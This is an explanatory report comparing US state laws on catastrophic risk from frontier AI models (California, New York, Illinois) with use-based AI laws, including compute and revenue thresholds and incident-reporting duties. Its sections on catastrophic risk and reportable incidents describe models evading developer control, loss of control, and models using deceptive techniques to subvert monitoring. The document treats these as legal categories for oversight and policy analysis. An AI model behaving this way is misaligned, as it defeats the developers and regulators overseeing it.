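# State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI models compared with laws on how AI is used

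## Background: two kinds of state AI law

State legislatures in the United States regulate artificial intelligence in two main ways. Frontier statutes impose duties on the companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models, because such models might contribute to a catastrophe. These statutes define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Use-based laws regulate AI according to what people use it for, such as hiring or lending, regardless of the underlying model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier statutes. Colorado and Texas have well-known use-based laws, and in 2026 Connecticut combined parts of both kinds in one act.

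A piece of software can fall under both kinds of law, one, or neither. Following a product from the first training run to the person it affects helps show why.

### From a trained model to a decision about a person

Most of the AI products in the news are built on a foundation model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines this as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York's law uses the same words. The definition covers the models behind the big chatbots but not a program that only reads mammograms.

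The company that makes such a model is its developer. It collects large amounts of text, images and computer code, then runs computers that use this material to adjust billions of numerical parameters (the model's "weights") until the model predicts the material well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The frontier statutes cover frontier models, which they define as foundation models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to do that many. After this first run, the developer trains the model further, on chosen examples and by rewarding good answers, then tests it. The developer's staff may use the model for some time before anyone outside the company can.

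Most people use or are affected by the model only through a product somebody else has built on it. Suppose a software firm pays the developer for access and writes a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain buys the program and interviews the top twenty. The supermarket chain is the deployer, meaning the business or public body that uses an AI system on or for other people. The applicant ranked 200th has probably never heard of the software firm and may not know that a model was involved.

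In practice, the chain from developer to deployer varies. A company that trains a frontier model can also sell its own chatbot to the public and use the model to sort its own job applicants, which makes it developer, product maker and deployer at once. A bank can write a small scoring formula for loans and use it without a foundation model.

Legislators can place duties on any link in the chain, and they have tried most of them. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered suppliers of computing power, the earliest link, as well as auditors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that California's later SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. Those duties can begin before a model is released. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts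 training a large enough model, and a large developer must have a plan for the risks of models that it uses only internally. All three frontier statutes also require a developer to publish a report when it makes a new frontier model available to others.

Some laws regulate what an AI product generates. California's SB 942 requires companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users to offer a tool for detecting their output, according to the law firm Cooley. Colorado's law instead regulates the use of AI in decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations and the like, when its output has a real influence on a consequential decision, such as one about access to a job, a home, a loan, insurance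 or health care. Coverage does not depend on training compute, so the law can cover a bank's simple formula but not a frontier model that writes advertising copy.

The two kinds of law also use the same words for different things, so they are easy to misread. In Colorado, a "developer" is a business that makes or sells a covered decision tool, makes a component meant for one, or modifies some other system so that it becomes one. In the supermarket example, the software firm is clearly a developer. The company that trained the underlying model is one only if it designed, marketed or contracted for its model to be part of such a tool, and not if the software firm built the model in without that company's actual knowledge. "Deploy" also has two meanings. Under the New York and Illinois frontier statutes, a developer deploys a model by releasing it, that is, making it available to a third party,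 whereas under Colorado's law the deployer in the example is the supermarket.

### Why states legislate, and what limits them

Congress has passed no general AI law. States have broad power to legislate on public safety, consumer protection and employment unless federal law prevents it, and they have used that power heavily. The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 1,033 AI-related bills in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025). Only about three in ten would have put obligations on industry. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan observe in *The new frontier* that most bills addressed one or two particular harms rather than AI as a whole.

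Enforcement falls mostly to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue a company on the state's behalf. The new AI laws in New York, Illinois and Colorado all assign this job to the attorney general, and none creates a new right for injured individuals to sue.

A state law can bind companies far outside the state. New York's applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, so a developer with customers nationwide will find it hard to avoid. For this reason, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three frontier statutes together amount to a de facto national standard. That may well prove right, though California's is the only one of the three in force until 1 January 2027.

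The main legal threat to all these laws is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as S&P Global (2026) reported. States also displace local laws. According to the bill summary at Plural Policy, SB 53 displaces local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois act makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so an Illinois city cannot write its own frontier law. Cities elsewhere have regulated uses of AI, though, and New York City did so before any state in the table below passed its law.

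### The main laws and their dates

| Law | Became law | What it covers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier statutes** | | | |
| California SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | 29 September 2025 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, incident reports and whistleblower protection | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Much the same as California, with faster incident reports and a state office to receive them, but no whistleblower protection | 1 January 2027 |
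| Illinois SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | 6 July 2026 | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| **Use-based laws** | | | |
| New York City Local Law 144 | December 2021 | Bias audits and notices for automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion | 1 January 2023; the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023 |
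| Colorado SB 24-205 | May 2024 | "High-risk" AI in consequential decisions, with a duty of care against discrimination | Due on 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never enforced |
| Texas TRAIGA (Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act) | 22 June 2025 | Bans on AI built or used with certain harmful intentions, and rules for state agencies | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 14 May 2026 | Notices, explanations and human review when ADMT influences a consequential decision | 1 January 2027 |
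| **Mixed** | | | |
| Connecticut SB 5 | 2026 | AI in employment, companion chatbots, marking of synthetic content, and protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers | First duties from 1 October 2026 |

California's SB 53 was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, and Governor Gavin Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, and only on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment brought New York's act close to California's.

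The amendment also moved the RAISE Act's starting date, so older summaries of the act are often wrong. Under the original text, the law took effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December 2025, that is 19 March 2026, the date given in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a legal database's copy of one section. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the ninety days with a fixed date of 1 January 2027. Hochul signed it on 27 March, eight days after the original date, so anyone who looked up the law that month could have found it apparently in force. The official code, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), as revised on 3 April, lists the whole article as effective on 1 January 2027.

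The Illinois law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates) may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor take effect a year later.

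Colorado has the most complicated history of the group. Its 2024 act was one of the first state attempts at a comprehensive AI law, and the technology industry objected almost immediately. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026. Weeks before the new date, it replaced the act with a much narrower law, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes as a "lighter disclosure-focused framework."

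It is safer to say that Colorado never enforced its 2024 act than that it repealed the act before it took effect, though the second description is common and close enough in practice. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old act was due to start, and does not postpone the old act in the meantime. *Colorado's AI Landscape*, by Lowenstein Sandler, explains that the old act did not operate because of a lawsuit and because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer.

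The replacement may have a slow start too. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement of the new law as suspended because of xAI's suit against the 2024 act. The starting date has not moved. In late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January for Colorado. It noted that California's regulations on automated decisions, made by the state's privacy agency under its consumer privacy law, begin on the same day. Four sets of duties, two of each kind, therefore start on 1 January 2027.

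Texas's law, TRAIGA, is a less clear example of a use-based law than Colorado's. Its prohibitions depend on what the person building or using the system intended, and it has no list of covered decisions for private business. Among other things, it prohibits AI intended to incite self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It is still a use-based law because it regulates systems according to their purpose and applies to small and large models alike.

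Connecticut's act includes both kinds of law. It requires employers to state whether layoffs are related to AI when they give the official notice required for large layoffs, and it protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. Whistleblower protection is only one part of what California and Illinois enacted, however, and New York's frontier statute doesn't include it. Most of the Connecticut provisions that S&P Global describes concern particular uses of AI, above all in employment.

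## Which developers the frontier statutes cover: computing power and revenue

The three frontier statutes use computing power and revenue to decide which companies have duties. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has considerably more duties. A company with billions in sales, such as a bank or a phone maker, has no duties under these laws unless it trains a model above the computing threshold.

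The revenue test counts all sales by a developer and its affiliates, not only sales of AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, and the Illinois General Assembly used the same definition. An oil company's AI subsidiary would therefore be large from its first frontier model, even if the subsidiary had never sold anything. An outside investor's revenue counts only if the investor has control, but neither act defines "control". Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer whose sales first pass $500 million in 2027 becomes large on 1 January 2028.

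California's duties divide like this:

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Which models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer | Each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Frontier models |
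| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Frontier models |
| Refrain from silencing or punishing risk staff who report dangers | Every frontier developer | Any foundation model |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model it releases |
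| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Frontier models |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for risk staff | Large frontier developers | Any foundation model |

Illinois adds its audit and disclosure statement for large developers, and New York leaves out the two whistleblower duties.

The revenue test matters even more than the table suggests, because the main civil penalties in California and Illinois apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that releases a model without a transparency report has broken the law, but the attorney general cannot fine it under the act. (In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can still take a frontier developer of any size to court.)

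### Counting the operations

Neither California nor Illinois prescribes a method for counting training compute. Engineers usually start from the rule of thumb that it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Many large models use only part of their network for each token, in which case the formula counts only the parameters in use.

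Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This model is 4% below the threshold. If the developer trains it further by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to programming problems, and this adds 10% to the computing used, the total rises to 1.056 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Adding a little over 4% would also have put it above the threshold.

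Additions of that size used to be rare. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper critical of compute thresholds, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that when such thresholds first appeared, most people assumed that the first, text-predicting stage of training took about 99% of the total computing power. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that the later stages took 10 to 20%. If they take 20%, any model whose first stage took more than 8 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold.

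A model can also cross the threshold after its release. Suppose the developer releases the 9.6 × 10^25 version in March, when the statutes impose no duties for it, and keeps training it over the summer. The September version may be a frontier model, and if it is, the developer has to publish a transparency report when releasing it.

The two acts differ slightly on when a company becomes a frontier developer and whether it stays one. California's definition includes anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. A company that starts a training run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day and remains one after the run ends. The Illinois act uses "trains" instead of "has trained" and does not mention intention. Under a strict reading, a company that trained one frontier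 model years ago and has since trained only smaller ones could cease to be a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because it would be an odd result for an act whose duties concern models already in use.

### Cases the wording leaves open

Both acts count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This rule is clear enough for a company that trains one model from start to finish, but much of the industry works differently.

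One common method is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Suppose the student has 200 billion parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher that uses 1.2 trillion parameters at a time. Training the student takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is well below the threshold. Generating the text takes about two operations per teacher parameter per token, or 7.2 × 10^25. If the synthetic data counts, the total is 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list this among the questions that a compute threshold has to settle, and the California and Illinois acts do not settle it. Producing data beforehand looks more like a separate job than part of "the original training run", so the lower figure is probably the right one. The case for counting the operations used to train the teacher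 is weaker still. It would be stronger if the developer had made the student by cutting down the teacher's own weights, since the teacher would then be the earlier model that the developer modified.

Failed runs raise a similar problem. Long runs crash, and engineers restart them from a saved copy. If the run in the first example lost 5% of its work this way, the machines performed 1.008 × 10^26 operations, but only 9.6 × 10^25 contributed to the finished model. One can argue that the developer used all of that computing power to train the model, or that the discarded work should not count because it did not train the model. It is also unclear whether to count computing power spent on an experimental technique that did not improve the model. The developer does the initial count and will presumably prefer the lower number.

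Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a model that keeps learning while customers use it. If each update to the weights is a material modification, almost any popular model of this type will eventually pass 10^26 operations, and the threshold will no longer separate strong models from weak ones.

Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so the company that fine-tunes it may not be the one that trained it. If company A trains such a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and company B fine-tunes a copy with 10^22, perhaps to remove A's safeguards, B's version is still a frontier model because the count includes the original run. B itself is probably not a frontier developer in California, where the definition depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and B has used a ten-thousandth of the required amount. It would then have no duties under the statute,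 whatever its revenue. Illinois left out the words about the person's own use, so B's position there is less certain. A frontier model could even have no frontier developer. If A stops at 9.8 × 10^25 operations and B adds 3 × 10^24, the model passes the threshold although neither company has.

The revenue test fits poorly when a laboratory has ample funding but nothing to sell. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but investment is not revenue, so it would be an ordinary frontier developer. It would need no safety framework and could not be fined under the act. If it kept the model in-house, it wouldn't have to publish a transparency report either, since that duty begins with release. California's legislators wrote in their findings of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and acknowledged that such companies'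 models may need further legislation one day. That reason for sparing small companies doesn't apply to this laboratory, because it is not behind the frontier.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

A more basic objection is that training compute is a poor indicator of what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the law routinely uses proxies, but they object to this one. California's vetoed SB 1047 had already used a threshold of 10^26 operations. No research showed that models become dangerous at that point. The bill's supporters meant the threshold to roughly identify the generation of models after GPT-4.

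In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which gained its advantage from reinforcement learning and from spending time working through a problem before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. They add that such models do better on many tasks when they have more time to work through a problem, and that the operations they perform while answering don't count as training compute. Two companies could therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model with no change in its legal status.

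A fixed threshold also goes out of date as training runs grow and as developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability. Our World in Data, using a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 operations. If that growth continues, a threshold of 10^26 will cover more and more models that are far from the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26 model with 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, and with 2.8 × 10^24 the year after that. A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could be trained with less computing than the threshold after about fifteen months. This is an extrapolation,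 and efficiency may not improve equally for every kind of task, but even half that rate would matter for a law that legislators expect to last for years.

One reason to keep a compute threshold is that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, nobody has devised a better test based on a model's technical properties. A law could refer directly to dangerous behaviour, such as a stable tendency to deceive, but researchers dispute how to measure it, and it may emerge in the middle of training. These laws are also meant partly to gather evidence before such behaviour is plain. The statutes limit the burden of covering too many companies, since a company that passes the compute test but not the revenue test only has to publish a short list of facts at release, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. This answers the worry about burdening small firms fairly well, but it doesn't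 address capable models below the threshold.

### Anthropic's models below the threshold

Those models turn out to be common. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, links to a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that companies might keep their models just under a threshold to avoid the law, but models far below it suggest ordinary efficiency instead.

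Anthropic is almost certainly still a large frontier developer. "Most" allows for some models above the threshold, and in California one such model is enough. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on training runs in the same discussion, guesses that the larger Mythos and Fable models are above the threshold and several Opus models are below it.

The table shows why the company's status settles so little. Nearly every duty of a large frontier developer concerns its frontier models. Suppose such a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations:

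- It need not publish a transparency report for the model, and its safety framework need not cover it.
- Its summaries of risk from internal use can leave the model out.
- If the model is involved in something that would otherwise count as a critical safety incident, California and Illinois encourage a report but do not require one.
- The Illinois auditor checks compliance with the framework and transparency duties, and so has nothing to check for this model.
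- The ban on misleading statements probably does not apply either, because both acts define catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models.

California's whistleblower chapter is the exception because its own definition of catastrophic risk refers to any foundation model. A member of the risk staff who warns the attorney general about the smaller model is therefore protected, as long as the employer is a frontier developer. Illinois has no separate definition, so the same employee there would have to rely on other whistleblower law or show that the company had violated the act.

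A company whose models all stay under 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, and even California's whistleblower chapter does not bind it.

Anthropic can still publish the same reports for every model, but a state can't demand them for every model. Legislators could close much of this gap without changing the threshold of 10^26 operations by extending the other duties to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, as California has done with its whistleblower protections. A company would still have to train one model above the threshold to come under the law, but the size of each later model would matter less. This would add paperwork for small models that pose no serious risk, so a sensible version would probably exempt models much less capable than the company's best.

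The disclosure also showed that outsiders knew little about Claude's training compute. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, three times the threshold, and revised the guess afterwards. Epoch AI has no training compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, and many of those are the newest leading models. When a company reports no figure, the group estimates one from details such as the hardware and how long it ran, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. A transparency report need not state training compute, so California's attorney general could find it hard to tell that a company had wrongly treated a model as exempt, unless an employee came forward. From 2027 Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, but not a list of their models.

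### Spending as a trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company instead. A law might apply to any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing power. The proposal is part of their wider case for regulating companies instead of models or uses, but it can be judged separately as a trigger. It would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, and a company that reached the frontier with a series of small, efficient models. Nobody would have to decide whether synthetic data or a crashed run counts towards a particular model, since the company pays for both.

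Kaplan's post gives this idea some support. It describes algorithmic progress as the main source of recent gains in capability, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A developer can use a great deal of computing on experiments and then train the final model with relatively little. A test that covers only the final model misses those experiments, which a test of yearly spending would include.

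Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in December 2026, and it is now before California legislators. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would apply to a "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The bill's limits on development are far stricter than anything in SB 53, which may explain the high spending threshold.

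The second condition addresses a weakness of a pure spending test, which would cover a maker of self-driving cars that spends billions on AI but has no general-purpose model. There is little reason to make such a company write a plan for biological weapons risks. Someone still has to decide which salaries and experiments count as frontier research, and a company near the limit can classify them to suit itself, much as it could with operations. A spending test also depends on the frontier staying expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote of five to ten American firms spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a company a year or two behind can spend a small fraction of that and still build a model as capable as the one that worried legislators. Neither kind of trigger would cover that company unless legislators kept lowering the threshold.

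Lowering only the compute threshold has met resistance. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill, and argued that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute of the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

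That is about right for GPT-6 Astra but wrong for the Claude models that Kaplan described a few days later, which advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of 10^27. Sacks's worry about start-ups is more persuasive, since a threshold of 10^25 alone would reach many companies as computing gets cheaper. Adding a revenue or spending condition would exempt most of them. SB 27 has the same 10^25 figure as the draft he criticised, and no start-up with a modest budget would come near it.

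### Who can change the definitions

California's legislators expected the law's thresholds to become outdated. They required the state's Department of Technology to review the evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department sends its recommendations to the Legislature but cannot change the definitions itself, so even an urgent correction requires a new act.

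SB 53 also tells the department to consider whether a company can determine before training if the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether people other than the developer can verify the result. Training compute meets the first criterion reasonably well because developers budget for a run before starting it, although later reinforcement learning can make that budget inaccurate. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken estimates of Claude show. Spending is easier to verify where auditors already examine a company's accounts, but only if the law defines frontier research in terms an accountant can apply. The department must consult academics, industry, the open-source community and others.

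The act also requires the department to align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend the same figure for California.

Illinois's procedure is looser and starts later. Its emergency management agency must report by 1 January 2029, and yearly from then on, with "recommended updates to this Act, if any". The act doesn't list definitions for the agency to review or set criteria for reviewing them. The first report is due two and a half years after the act became law. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, developers would by then need about 88 times less computing for the same result, so matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in July 2026 would take little more than 10^24.

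## What counts as catastrophic risk, and which incidents must be reported

The definition of "catastrophic risk" determines which dangers a frontier developer's safety framework must address, and the definition of "critical safety incident" determines which events the developer must report to the state. California, New York and Illinois use the same wording for both. New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), differ from California's only in trivial details such as "fifty" for "50".

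A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it or using it in-house, will materially contribute to a very large loss. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
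- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

### How large a loss, and how likely

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that kills 11 people and seriously injures 40 is just over the threshold. Harm to people is not added to harm to property, so an incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold. Property can be intangible, so it probably includes stolen data as well as stolen money. All three states exclude falls in share value, so if a bank's shares lose $5 billion after a cyberattack, that loss does not count as damage. New York's exclusion is in a separate section of the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. A hospital chain that loses a month's income while its computers are down is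 a harder case, because income it never received may not count as property.

The acts set no minimum probability for a "material" risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as the certain death of a thousand, but a developer has to decide for itself whether that chance is high enough to count, and a court or regulator may later disagree.

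"Materially contribute" is a fairly low bar for causation. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor", according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Suppose a terrorist group has a pathogen, a laboratory and trained staff, and uses a model to fix the one step it keeps getting wrong. Under the earlier wording, the developer could have argued that mass murder by terrorists was not a probable consequence of training a model. The present wording requires only that the model's help made a real difference.

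### One incident or two hundred

None of the acts defines "single incident", so it is unclear whether related attacks count as one. For example, if a frontier model acting without human oversight carried out ransomware attacks on 200 companies, and each attack cost $10 million, the total would be $2 billion. That is twice the threshold, but each attack alone would be only a hundredth of it.

The phrase continues "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, which suggests counting what the model did rather than its victims. The California Legislature also instructed that its act be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours adding the victims' losses together. If one running copy of the model planned a whole campaign and carried it out over a weekend through the same flaw in a widely used program, that would naturally be one incident. If 200 unrelated gangs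 each set their own copy to work over a year, there are 200 incidents. The difficult case is one gang that uses the same model for six months and gives it a new target every day or so. American courts face a similar problem when they count the "occurrences" under an insurance policy, and most of them look for a common cause. That test would help here only up to a point, since even the unrelated gangs' attacks have the model in common.

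The answer probably matters less for safety planning than for reporting. A developer that can foresee 200 such attacks can usually also foresee one attack on a much bigger target, so it has to address the capability either way. After the attacks, however, how they are counted can determine whether the developer must report them to the state. If they count as one incident, the loss passes $1 billion with the 101st company, but if they count as 200 incidents, the financial loss doesn't trigger a report, however long the campaign lasts.

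The single-incident condition also excludes harm that builds up through ordinary use. If 100,000 people each lose $20,000 to scams that criminals wrote with the same model, the losses again total $2 billion, but few people would call them one incident.

### The routes to catastrophe and the exclusions

The weapons category requires only that the model help, even if people do everything else. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it excludes advice on conventional explosives.

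A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so helping a person carry one out is not enough. If a criminal used a model to write attack software and approved every step, the attack would not count under this heading, even if it did $3 billion of damage. This gap is surprising because California's legislators named AI-enabled hacking among their concerns. An attack would probably count if the criminal typed one instruction and left the model running for a week, though the acts do not define "meaningful".

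The comparison with human crimes avoids the question of whether software can commit a crime, but it creates another problem because murder depends on a state of mind. If a model running a chemical plant made an error that killed 60 workers, the comparable human crime might be manslaughter, which is not on the list. The accident would then count only if the model had also evaded control, for example by overriding the operators' commands. Evading control is the broadest category because it requires no crime, and none of the acts defines it.

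The law excludes three kinds of risk. One is risk from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion covers a model that repeats a textbook's description of a toxin, but not one that turns fifty scattered papers into a working procedure, because the procedure was not public even though each fact was. A developer also cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

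Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as a military cyber operation, but does not mention state or foreign governments. The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little to the main definition, though it may reassure a developer whose model played a minor role in an attack, such as formatting a spreadsheet that the attacker used.

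### Existential risk

Existential risk usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. None of the three statutes uses the term or mentions extinction. California's findings come closest, listing "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks. New York's legislature copied much of that text but referred to catastrophic risks only in general terms.

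The definitions nevertheless cover the best-known ways AI might cause extinction. An engineered pandemic could fall under weapons assistance, and a model that seized power against its developer's wishes would be evading control. Both would pass the threshold of 50 people. The acts put all risks above that threshold in the same category, with the same duties, whether 51 people might die or eight billion. A developer may set several levels of danger in its own framework, but it does not have to.

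Some existential scenarios fit the definition of catastrophic risk badly. In one, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI systems for years, until they can no longer take them back. This may involve no single incident, crime or death. The acts also treat evading control as a way of causing harm, not as a harm in itself, so a permanent loss of control that killed nobody and destroyed nothing would be outside the definition.

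A state agency could not act after human extinction, so the value of incident reporting for this risk depends almost entirely on which warning signs developers must report.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report an event of any of these kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
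- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under these acts, a developer must report stolen weights or loss of control only once at least one person has been injured, however capable the model is. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also covers tampering with or stealing the weights of any foundation model if this damages property. That definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not extend the company's duty to report.

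In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) read the category of materialized catastrophic risk as requiring the full 50 casualties or $1 billion. This fits the text better than a broader reading, because catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of mass harm. The broader reading would also count small-scale harm, such as a botched biological attack that made five people ill.

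California's bill was broader at first, but an amendment limited certain categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California State Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. New York and Illinois then adopted the narrower categories along with the rest of the definition.

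### Deadlines, recipients and secrecy

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
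| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | Same | Same |
| Yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

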